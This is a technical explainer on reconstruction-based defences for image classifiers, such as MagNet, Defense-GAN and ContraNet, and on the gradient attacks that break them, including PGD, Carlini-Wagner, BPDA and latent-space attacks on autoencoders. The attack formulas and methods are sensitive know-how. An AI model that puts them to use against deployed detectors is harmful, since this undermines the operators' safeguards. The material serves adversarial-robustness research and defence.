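# Checking a classifier's label with a conditional generative model: analysis-by-synthesis defences and the attacks on them

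## How a generator can check a classifier's label

Analysis-by-synthesis defences protect image classifiers against deliberate manipulation. An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs one label from a fixed list. An attacker can usually make it output a wrong label by changing those numbers too slightly for a person to notice. The defence adds a second model that generates a picture from the classifier's label. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*, illustrate this with traffic signs. An attacker alters a photo of a sign for vehicles over 3.5 tonnes until the classifier outputs "speed limit 80 km/h". The second model then generates a speed-limit sign, which does not match the photo, so the system rejects the input.

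The defender can use this check without knowing how the attacker changed the input. However, the generative model is usually a neural network too, so attackers can target it with the same tools.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition in which the attacker adds a perturbation δ to a natural image x. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example if δ is small and the classifier labels the result wrongly. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one label that the attacker has picked, called the target class.

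Calling a perturbation δ "small" requires a norm to measure its size and a perturbation budget to limit it. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. In a 28 × 28 greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.03 gives an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of 0.84. Shifting one pixel by 0.84 gives the same L2 size but an L-infinity size 28 times larger. A defence can work well in one norm and badly in another, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget.

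Images of that size come from MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The other commonly used dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested detectors on both datasets and warned against relying on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from CIFAR-10's.

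*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies limiting the attacker to small changes on the grounds that a small enough change leaves the picture's true class alone, so a new label must be an error. The paper concedes that limits on the norm of the change match real-world threats poorly, but argues that a system which fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Analysis-by-synthesis defences also need the true class to stay the same. If the altered photo still shows a truck, a picture of the wrong class should look different from it, and the defence relies entirely on that difference to detect the error.

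### What the attacker knows

A budget is only part of a threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Knowledge is where papers on detection most often talk past each other. Carlini and Wagner separate three cases:

- A zero-knowledge attacker targets the bare classifier, unaware that a detector exists.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters as well as the classifier's and tries to fool both.
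- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector itself.

The first is a detector-unaware attack. An attack designed around the defence, as in the second case, is an adaptive attack.

Papers differ on whether a "white-box" attacker has access to the defence as well as the classifier. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses the term for full access to both the model and its defences, and calls this the most common evaluation setting in the field. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as complete access to the target model, which leaves open whether a detector added to that model counts. The traffic-sign paper, which introduced a detector called ContraNet, uses it for an attacker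 who has access to the classifier while the defence stays secret. Its "white-box" results therefore apply to Carlini and Wagner's weakest attacker, and readers who assume the common meaning would badly overrate them.

One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined was an MNIST classifier to which Grosse and colleagues had added an extra class for adversarial examples, training the network to recognise them. It caught 98.5% of images made to fool the original classifier. But when Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the defended network, it succeeded every time. The average L2 length of the perturbation grew from 2.05 to 2.26, so the attacker needed about 10% more distortion.

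Carlini and colleagues treat success against an attacker unaware of the detector as a bare minimum that implies nothing about stronger attackers. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the method is public. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Attacks must also stay within the limits the defence claims to cover. If a defence promises robustness to perturbations up to an L2 length of 1.5, only an attack within that limit breaks it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks to models that predict how an environment will change, likewise classes any test of a fixed perturbation on a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and denies that it can support a claim about attackers who know the defence.

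A defence that survives its designers' adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they took from leading machine-learning conferences, although the designers had tested nearly all of them with attacks meant to be adaptive. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

Papers usually report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack fails, either because the label stays correct or because the detector rejects the input. Some include only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

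### How an attack finds the change

Neural networks are differentiable, so an attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient of any score with respect to the pixels, which is how much the score would change with a tiny change in each pixel. Most attacks use this gradient to choose how to change the pixels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging image inside it. The attack starts at a random point within the budget around x and repeats one update:

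xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · g)

Here g is the direction that raises the classifier's loss fastest, α is the step size, and Proj pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an L-infinity budget, g is the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and Proj clips each pixel to its permitted range.

The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it. It minimises

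‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i and t is the target class. The second term falls as the target class pulls ahead of its nearest rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches κ. A larger κ yields adversarial examples that the classifier labels with more confidence. The attacker finds the constant c by binary search: with c too small the label does not change, with c too large the image drifts further than it has to.

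Randomness in a defence makes a single gradient unreliable, because the next run will use different random numbers. The standard solution is expectation over transformation. The attacker samples the defence's randomness n times, computes the gradient for each sample and follows the mean, which approximates the gradient of the defence's expected output.

Gradients can also be missing or useless because the defence contains a step that can't be differentiated, or because they shrink to almost zero on the way back to the pixels. These and random gradients are called obfuscated gradients. They make an attack fail without removing any adversarial examples. When a step can't be differentiated, attackers commonly run it unchanged on the forward pass and substitute a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Some defences that use a generator run a long internal search for each input,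 and this search can make a naive attack fail even when the defence is weak.

An attacker who wants to fool both a classifier and a detector needs a single objective that covers both. Carlini and Wagner did this against a detector by Gong and colleagues by combining the two networks into one classifier with an extra class, which gets the highest score exactly when the detector would flag the input. They then ran their usual attack on the combined classifier, targeting one of the ordinary classes, and it succeeded on every image. They also found that the most obvious objective often makes a defence seem much more robust than it is, so an attack may fail only because its objective was badly chosen.

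### Three kinds of generator

A conditional generator, written G(z, y), makes a picture from a label y and a latent vector z. The label fixes the class, and the latent vector, a list of numbers, fixes the rest, such as pose, colour and background.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. An encoder maps an image to a distribution q(z|x) over latent vectors, and a decoder maps a latent vector back to an image. Training raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the image:

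log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The expectation E is the average over latent vectors z drawn from q(z|x). The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds x. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder's output for departing from a fixed bell-shaped distribution p(z). *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the decoder's errors follow a normal distribution. The first term is then the negative squared pixel distance between the image and its reconstruction, up to scale and a constant, so comparing likelihoods largely means comparing reconstruction distances. A designer can make a VAE conditional by feeding it the label or by training a separate VAE for each class.

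A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator in competition with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes a popular way to add labels, in which the generator takes y as well as z and an auxiliary classifier predicts the label of every image, real or generated. GANs make sharp images, but *MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out that a plain conditional GAN draws z at random, so even under the correct label "bird" it may return a yellow bird on a green tree when the input was a red bird in a blue sky. To check labels with a GAN, the designer has to add a way of finding the z that suits the input.

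A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of many steps, with the label as an extra input each time. It can also start from a partly noised copy of an input, and the result then keeps some of that input's layout. Both the noise and the number of steps complicate an attacker's gradient calculations.

### The reconstruction check

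With a classifier C, a conditional generator G and a measure of distance d, the check has three steps.

1. Classify the input: y = C(x).
2. Reconstruct the input under that label: x′ = G(E(x), y), where E is an encoder that computes the latent vector in one pass. Alternatively, search for the z that minimises d(x, G(z, y)) and use the image it gives.
3. Reject the input if d(x, x′) > t. Otherwise accept the label y.

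ContraNet uses an encoder, which is fast but gives the attacker another network to fool. Schott and colleagues distrusted their own encoder for that reason and used it only in training. At test time, their model searches for z by gradient descent, which requires running the generator many times for every input and can stop at a poor solution. The choice of distance d involves a similar trade-off. Pixel-by-pixel distance is simple and hard to manipulate, but it is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing. A learned metric is a better guide, but it is another network open to attack.

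The defender uses clean images to set the threshold t. If 5% of them have a reconstruction distance above t, the false-positive rate is 5%. Lowering t catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images, so a detection rate is informative only when reported with its false-positive rate. For example, with the extra-class approach that did so well on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner could reach 70% detection on CIFAR-10 only by rejecting 40% of clean images.

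Yang and colleagues argue in the ContraNet paper that the check should survive adaptive attacks because an attacker can remove the mismatch only by making the image actually resemble the target class, at which point the label is no longer wrong. This argument would be decisive if G could produce only faithful images of class y and if E and d could not be misled. Whether real generators come close enough to that has to be tested experimentally.

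A generative classifier also uses a conditional generative model, but without C. It fits a model p(x|y) of the images in each class and applies Bayes' rule, picking the label with the largest p(x|y)p(y). If the classes are equally common and distance stands in for likelihood, it reconstructs the input under every label and picks the label with the smallest distance. This takes one reconstruction per class, while the check takes one per input, so it is practical for ten digits but takes much more computation for a thousand kinds of object. Because the generative classifier only compares fits, an attacker can defeat it by making a wrong class fit better than the right one, even if both fit badly. Defeating the check requires fooling C and also getting the distance under C's label below t.

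### Where the name comes from

"Analysis by synthesis" began in speech research at MIT. *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques* (Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues, 1961) uses the term for a system that generates trial signals, compares each with the input, and reports the settings that produced the best match. It traces the idea to a 1951 paper by MacKay and to work by Halle and Stevens from 1959. Stevens and Halle ran the method on the TX-0, an early MIT computer, to measure the resonances of vowels, and *Speech recognition* (Halle and Stevens, 1962) proposed a recogniser that turns speech into phonemes in the same way. *Analysis by Synthesis* (Bever and Poeppel, 2010) traces the idea's later spread to general psychology, where Ulric Neisser argued in 1967 that seeing and hearing are acts of reconstruction, and then to Bayesian theories of perception. *Vision as Bayesian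 inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) applied it to human vision. Schott and colleagues used the name for their generative classifier for MNIST, the ABS model. The speech systems searched for the whole description of a signal, as a generative classifier does. The reconstruction check is a reduced version that takes the most important part of the description, the label, from a classifier the defender has reason to doubt.

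### A four-pixel example

Suppose that images have four pixels and there are two classes, A and B. The latent vector is a single number z, the brightness. The generator for class A makes images of the form z(1, 1, 0, 0), bright on the left and dark on the right, and the generator for class B makes z(0, 0, 1, 1). The input x = (0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1) is a slightly noisy A.

Under label A the best choice is z = 1. Every pixel is then off by 0.1, and the squared distance is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Under label B the best choice is z = 0.1, which matches the right-hand pixels exactly but misses the left-hand ones entirely, so the squared distance is 0.81 + 1.21 = 2.02. With any threshold between these two squared distances, such as t = 0.2, the check accepts x when the classifier outputs A and rejects it when an attacker has made the classifier output B.

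To make B pass, an adaptive attacker must reduce the squared distance under B from 2.02 to 0.2, which means reducing the distance from √2.02 ≈ 1.42 to √0.2 ≈ 0.45. The shortest route is straight towards the nearest B image, so the attacker has to move x by an L2 length of about 0.97. This is not a small perturbation, since it is roughly two thirds of the length of x.

The cheapest attack does not make x look like a B, though. It dims the two left-hand pixels and leaves the others alone:

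| Image | Squared distance under A | Squared distance under B | Check on label B | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.04 | 2.02 | rejects | A |
| (0.28, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.20 | accepts, at the threshold | A |
| (0.45, 0.65, 0.55, 0.55) | 0.63 | 0.63 | rejects | tie |

The dimmed image in the second row passes as B because both generators can make nearly black pictures, and the classes hardly differ close to black. A generative classifier still chooses A for this image, by a factor of nine. To make the classes tie, the attacker changes all four pixels by 0.45, an L2 length of 0.9. The resulting grey image fits neither class, and the check would reject it. So even with perfect generators, it is only roughly true that an attacker must turn the picture into a real member of the target class.

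A slightly more flexible generator for B could make w(1, 1, 0, 0) + z(0, 0, 1, 1) for any w and z. It could still draw every B image, but with w = 1 and z = 0.1 it would also reproduce x with a squared distance of 0.02, half the distance under A. The check would then accept the false label with no further change to the input, and a generative classifier would also pick B. Testing the generator only on B images with the label B would not reveal the problem.

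The check can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting clean inputs. Suppose the defender replaces the search for z with an encoder, and for the clean image x the encoder returns 1.3 where the best value is 1.0. The squared distance under the correct label A rises from 0.04 to 0.22, and the check rejects x. Raising t to tolerate such errors shortens the distance an attacker has to cover. Bell and colleagues stated in 1961 that the generator must be able to synthesise "all and only the signals to be analyzed". With the inaccurate encoder, the system fails to reproduce some of those signals, while the over-flexible generator for B can produce signals outside that set.

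## Reconstruction without the label: MagNet and Defense-GAN

The defences MagNet (2017) and Defense-GAN (2018) reconstruct the input without giving the generative model the classifier's label. Natural images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel grids, and both defences assume that adversarial examples fall outside it. A model trained only on clean images should then copy clean images well and adversarial ones badly, and its copy of an adversarial example should lose most of the perturbation.

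### MagNet

An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder that learn together to copy an image from input to output. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained autoencoders on clean images alone and used them for two kinds of detector and a "reformer":

- The reconstruction detector measures the L1 or L2 distance between the input x and its copy ae(x), and rejects x if the distance is above a threshold.
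- The output detector runs the classifier on both x and ae(x), and rejects x if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much.
- If every detector accepts x, the reformer passes ae(x) to the classifier in place of x, and the system outputs the label of the copy.

The output detector compares the classifier's probabilities for an image, P, with those for its reconstruction, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q. A very confident classifier puts nearly all the probability on one class for both images, which hides any difference. Meng and Chen therefore divided the classifier's raw scores by 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities.

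For MNIST, MagNet used two reconstruction detectors, each with a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% on validation images, and no output detector. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1%. For CIFAR-10, it used one reconstruction detector with the false-positive limit set to 0.5% and two output detectors with the limit set to 1%. Clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

The table gives a selection of their robust accuracy figures. The iterative attack works much like projected gradient descent.

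| Dataset | Attack | Budget | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Iterative | L-infinity 0.01 | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | no fixed limit | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, L0 | no fixed limit | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative | L-infinity 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative | L2 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative | L2 0.5 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
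| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | no fixed limit | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, L0 | no fixed limit | 0.0% | 77.5% |

Some of the CIFAR-10 scores are higher than the 86.8% for clean images, because rejecting an attacked image counts as a success. This also explains why MagNet did better at an L2 budget of 0.5 than at 0.25. Larger changes are easier for the detectors to catch, while the reformer works best on small ones. When Meng and Chen varied the confidence of the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 80% but dipped at intermediate confidence levels, where the reformer was already failing and the detectors were not yet catching enough images to make up for it.

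All of these were detector-unaware attacks, which the paper calls "blackbox". When the attacker knew the autoencoder and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the reformer, every adversarial example succeeded. Meng and Chen expected this and doubted that any defence could survive such an attacker, so they proposed keeping the autoencoder's parameters unpredictable. They trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, with a loss term that favoured differences between their reconstructions, and picked one at random at test time.

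With that random choice among eight autoencoders, accuracy was between 80% and 82%, mostly because the system usually picked a different autoencoder from the one the attacker had targeted. The attacker prepared each adversarial example for one autoencoder. Accuracy was about 0% when the system picked that one and above 90% when it picked another. A seven-in-eight chance of roughly 92.5% accuracy gives 81% overall. Meng and Chen had also removed the detectors for this test, because the standard attack could not handle them. The result shows that an example made for one autoencoder rarely fools another, but an attacker could prepare an example for more than one.

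### Breaking MagNet with a copy

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, prepared for many autoencoders at once. They accepted MagNet's own threat model, a limited-knowledge attacker who lacks the defender's trained autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a single image that would fool all of them, by minimising

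‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here Rⱼ is one of the attacker's reformers, and ℓ is the Carlini-Wagner term, which falls as the target class's score rises relative to the others. Dⱼ is a detector's score and τⱼ its threshold, so the last sum reaches zero once all the attacker's detectors accept the image. Carlini and Wagner set these thresholds to reject 1% of clean images, compared with the defender's 0.1%, and required the target class to win by a margin. These stricter requirements made the image more likely to fool the defender's 16 autoencoders, which Carlini and Wagner had never seen.

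The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. MagNet mainly made the attacker change the images more, raising the average L2 size of the change from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The attack had no fixed limit on the size of the change, so these figures do not give MagNet's accuracy at any particular limit. Still, the CIFAR-10 average is smaller than the 0.5 at which Meng and Chen had reported 83.3% accuracy.

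MagNet also failed against some attacks that used no knowledge of the defence. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) made adversarial examples on the bare classifier while keeping the L1 size of the change (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels) small. These examples got past MagNet on both datasets.

MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 may have been a poor model of natural images. It has three small convolutional layers and never shrinks the image, so it can learn to copy and lightly smooth almost any picture without learning what a truck looks like.

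### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the encoder with a search. They trained a GAN on clean images without labels, using the Wasserstein variant because it trains more stably. For each input x, the defence looks for

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

by running L steps of gradient descent from each of R random starting points. The classifier then labels the reconstruction G(z*) and never receives x itself. The defender can also use the remaining distance as a detector and reject inputs that the generator can't match.

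The search depends heavily on restarts. On MNIST, with 100 steps per start, going from one start to twenty raised accuracy from 70% to 99.7% on clean images and from 53% to 95% on attacked ones. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount (here 0.3) in a single step. The attacker computed it on a substitute classifier.

With ten starts, clean accuracy kept improving up to 1,600 steps, but accuracy under the same attack peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search begins to reproduce the adversarial noise along with the digit. This counts against the defence's main assumption, because it means the generator can reproduce at least part of the perturbation.

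They then tested attackers who knew the classifier, the defence and the random starting points. With 200 steps and ten starts, Defense-GAN kept between 95.6% and 98.9% accuracy on MNIST against the single-step attack at L-infinity 0.3, depending on the classifier. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack it kept between 91.6% and 98.9%, while MagNet kept less than 4%. They also tested CelebA, a set of face photographs, which they reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and classified by gender. Accuracy there was 91% to 93% against the single-step attack and 75% to 82% against Carlini-Wagner.

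Samangouei and colleagues argued that gradient attacks would be difficult because the attacker has to differentiate through every step of the search. As evidence, they reported that one classifier's accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200. However, a short search also produces worse copies of clean images. Another of their classifiers improved from 92.7% to 98.6% on clean images over the same range of steps, so the improvement under attack might have little to do with gradients.

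Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noticed that the Carlini-Wagner attack produced a wrong label at most 30% of the time, even though it had no limit on how far it could change the image. An attack with no such limit should always succeed, if only by turning the image into a different digit. They concluded that differentiating through the search had given the attack useless gradients.

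### Replacing the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues' solution was to avoid differentiating through the search at all. Write the defended system as f(g(x)), where g is the reconstruction step and f is the classifier. The defender designs g to return something close to its input, so that g(x) ≈ x. If g barely changes the image, its derivative should be close to that of a function that changes nothing, which is 1. The attack then runs as follows:

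1. Run the real reconstruction step to get x̂ = g(x), including the whole internal search.
2. Run the classifier on x̂ and compute the loss.
3. Differentiate the loss through the classifier only, to find how it changes with each pixel of x̂.
4. Apply that gradient to x as if x and x̂ were the same image, and take a small step.
5. Keep x within the budget, or penalise its distance from the original, and go back to the first step.

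This is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It replaces the gradient of f(g(x)) at x with the gradient of f at g(x). It also works when the non-differentiable step g doesn't return a near-copy of its input, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function that approximates g. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out.

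BPDA has to run the actual defence on the forward pass. If it used the approximation there too, it would be optimising against a different system from the one deployed. Athalye and colleagues found this completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a 2018 defence by Song and colleagues that uses a generative model to replace the input with a more probable image nearby. With the real forward pass, BPDA cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%, at an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

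The attack only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN on MNIST, leaving 55% accuracy. Its budget was 0.0051 in units of L2 length divided by the number of pixels, or about 4.0 in ordinary L2. That is large compared with the average of 1.45 needed to fool an undefended classifier in the same paper. It is still within the range the designers had claimed Defense-GAN could withstand, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 can produce an L2 length of 8.4.

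### Searching among the generator's own images

Athalye and colleagues also tried to find adversarial examples that the generator itself could draw. Instead of changing pixels, they changed the latent vector, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

so that G(z) stayed close to the original digit while the classifier labelled it wrongly. This needs only one pass through the generator per step, so the gradients behave well. The search succeeded for every image, and the average change was only 1.46 times what an undefended classifier required.

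If Defense-GAN's search always found the nearest image in the generator's range, it would return these adversarial examples unchanged and the classifier would mislabel them. In practice the search is imprecise and returns a slightly different image, which the classifier often labels correctly, so these examples failed against Defense-GAN as built. The 55% accuracy that remained under BPDA was therefore partly due to the search's imprecision, which is not a reliable defence. Carlini presented a complete break of Defense-GAN as an open challenge in a talk at a machine-learning conference in 2018.

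Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, a paper they revised in 2019, met the challenge. They started from a more general question: can the generator draw two nearly identical images that the classifier labels differently? Their attack searches for two latent vectors, z and z′, that push the classifier's outputs as far apart as possible, subject to

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

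The limit comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose x is a real image, x′ is an adversarial version of it at most ε away, and their reconstructions are G(z) and G(z′). The defence accepts only inputs within η of their reconstructions. The distance from G(z) to x is then at most η, from x to x′ at most ε, and from x′ to G(z′) at most η. Any successful attack on the defence must therefore produce a pair of generated images within 2η + ε of each other that the classifier labels differently. The pair search covers every such pair, including those that arise when the defence's search stops at a poor solution. Jalal and colleagues call it "overpowered" because the attacker may choose both images, and neither has to be close to a real one.

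To attack Defense-GAN on real test images, they had to fix x and search for a single z whose image G(z) stayed within the same 0.0051 budget. They also added random noise of a fixed length to G(z) before classifying it, and maximised the average loss over that noise. If the classifier is wrong throughout a small neighbourhood of G(z), it is still wrong when Defense-GAN's search lands slightly off target, which is where the earlier attempt had failed. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues had used for Defense-GAN, and to 5% with those its designers had recommended.

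Jalal and colleagues then used the pair search in training. They repeatedly searched for pairs that the current classifier labelled differently and trained it to agree on them, alongside ordinary adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares this to training against projected gradient descent. On MNIST, at an L2 budget of 1.5, accuracy against projected gradient descent was 96.26%, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method. The generator does no checking at test time, so an attacker has no search to get around.

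### What the label could add

MagNet's reconstruction detector and Defense-GAN's distance test both give x a score that doesn't depend on the classifier's label. Given the slightly noisy A of the four-pixel example, an unlabelled generator that can draw both classes simply returns the nearest A image. The squared distance is 0.04 whether the classifier outputs A or B, so with a threshold of 0.2 the input passes under the false label too. More generally, if the unlabelled generator covers exactly the images that the labelled one can draw across all its classes, then

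minimum over z of d(x, G(z)) = minimum over y and z of d(x, G(z, y))

The unlabelled test accepts an image that fits any class, while the labelled test requires it to fit the class the classifier named.

The difference matters most for the images that Athalye and colleagues found inside the generator's range. With an ideal search, these images have a reconstruction distance of zero, so no threshold can reject them without rejecting everything else. A labelled generator would have to reproduce the same image as a member of the target class. If the image still looks like a 7 and the classifier labels it 1, a good generator of 1s should fail to reproduce it.

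MagNet's output detector uses the classifier, but only to compare its outputs for an input x and the autoencoder's reconstruction ae(x). An attacker can evade the detector by making the classifier give the same wrong answer for both. MagNet's reformer and Defense-GAN also rely on the classifier for the final label, after cleaning up its input.

A perfect check would also reject clean images that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. MagNet's CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 9.4% of clean images. Whether these rejections count as false positives depends partly on the definition, since the labels are in fact wrong.

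None of this protects the reconstruction step. Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a defence similar to MagNet whose generator takes the suspect image as input and is meant to remove the perturbation. Their adversarial examples were on average 4.3 away from the originals, and the generator's outputs were 5.8 away, so the reconstruction amplified the perturbation.

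## Attacks that make a generator reconstruct the wrong image

Most label checks rely on an encoder as well as a generator, and attackers can fool encoders in much the same way as classifiers. The first papers on this were about other uses of autoencoders. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending latent vectors instead of pictures. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, altered so that the receiver's decoder produces a request for money.

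### Three attacks on an autoencoder

Kos and colleagues attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs. A VAE-GAN is a VAE whose decoder also trains against a GAN's discriminator, which makes its reconstructions sharper. Given an original image x, each attack looks for an altered image x* that minimises

λ · ‖x* − x‖₂ + ℓ(x*)

The first term keeps the change small, λ sets its weight, and ℓ differs between the attacks. With E for the encoder, G for the decoder and xₜ for an image of the target class:

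- The classifier attack trains a new classifier on the autoencoder's latent vectors. Here ℓ is that classifier's loss for the target class, given E(x*).
- The VAE-loss attack uses the VAE's own training loss, but compares the reconstruction G(E(x*)) with G(E(xₜ)) instead of with the input.
- The latent attack uses ℓ = ‖E(x*) − E(xₜ)‖₂, so it pulls the latent vector towards that of the target image. The attacker can also aim for the average latent vector of many images of the target class.

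Only the VAE-loss attack has to run the decoder at every step, which makes it about three times slower than the others.

To measure success automatically, Kos and colleagues re-encoded each reconstruction and ran their latent-vector classifier on the result. One success rate counts reconstructions that the classifier assigns to any class other than the original. The stricter rate counts only those it assigns to the target class. The table gives the stricter rate for VAE-GANs with target class 0, as a range over the nine other digits. SVHN is a set of colour photographs of house numbers.

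| Attack | MNIST: mean L2 change | MNIST: reconstructed as 0 | SVHN: mean L2 change | SVHN: reconstructed as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 29–90% | 1.77 | no effective setting found |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 97–100% | 2.36 | 0–6% |
| Latent | 2.96 | 96–100% | 2.80 | 48–71% |

On MNIST, the classifier attack fooled its own classifier almost every time, but the decoder often failed to produce the target digit. When the target was 4, the stricter success rate was zero for every starting digit. Many of the latent vectors the attack found were unlike anything in the training data, and the decoder turned them into unclear shapes.

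The MNIST figures don't show whether the latent attack beats the VAE-loss attack. In one pair of tables, Kos and colleagues reported identical success rates for the two attacks on all ninety combinations of digits, and said this was expected because the target images were the same. Two different objectives are unlikely to agree to the second decimal place, so one table is probably a copying error. On SVHN, the latent attack was visibly better, producing about 85 convincing zeros out of 100, compared with about 5 for the VAE-loss attack. On CelebA faces, which have no natural classes, Kos and colleagues judged both attacks by eye and preferred the VAE-loss results.

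These changes are large. The latent attack changed MNIST images by an average of 2.96, about twice the 1.45 that Athalye and colleagues needed to fool an undefended classifier. In a sample of twelve altered SVHN images, two looked like zeros and two more could pass for either a zero or the original digit.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, independently developed a similar latent attack and concluded that autoencoders are much harder to fool than classifiers. They compared latent distributions by Kullback-Leibler divergence and tried 100 weights on the size of the input change for each of 25 pairs of images. The reconstruction moved towards the target roughly in proportion to the input change. Attacking the decoder's output directly only blurred it.

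A classifier's raw scores also changed in proportion to the input. Its probabilities jumped only because the last layer turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. A reconstruction check reintroduces such a jump because it accepts or rejects an input by comparing a gradually changing distance with a threshold. An attacker only has to move the distance across that threshold and doesn't have to reach the target image.

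### What the attacker wants from the check

Both of Kos and colleagues' success rates compare the reconstruction with a class. A reconstruction check compares the reconstruction with the input, which changes the attacks that are useful. An attacker could try to make the generator reconstruct a different image, reconstruct the input closely under a wrong label, or reconstruct it poorly under the right label.

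In a **swapping** attack, the reconstruction becomes an image of the target class while the input still looks like the original. The attacks above were designed to do this, but it is counterproductive against a reconstruction check because it increases the distance between the input and its reconstruction. Swapping works against MagNet's reformer and Defense-GAN because they classify the reconstruction.

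Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, found signs that attacks that swap the reconstruction can be detected. They attacked NVAE, a large VAE with many layers of latent variables, using 45 altered face photographs. The altered photographs had a structural similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their reconstructions had a similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 to the reconstructions of the originals. The altered photographs were also more anomalous than real ones at every setting, as measured by a score based on the VAE's likelihood bound.

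**Matching.** The classifier outputs a wrong label y, and the reconstruction under y is close enough to the input to pass the check. The VAE-loss attack would need only a new target for this, the altered image itself in place of the reconstruction of xₜ. However, an encoder can't return a better latent vector than the best one available:

d(x*, G(E(x*), y)) ≥ minimum over z of d(x*, G(z, y))

Fooling the encoder therefore helps only if the generator can draw something close to x* under the wrong label.

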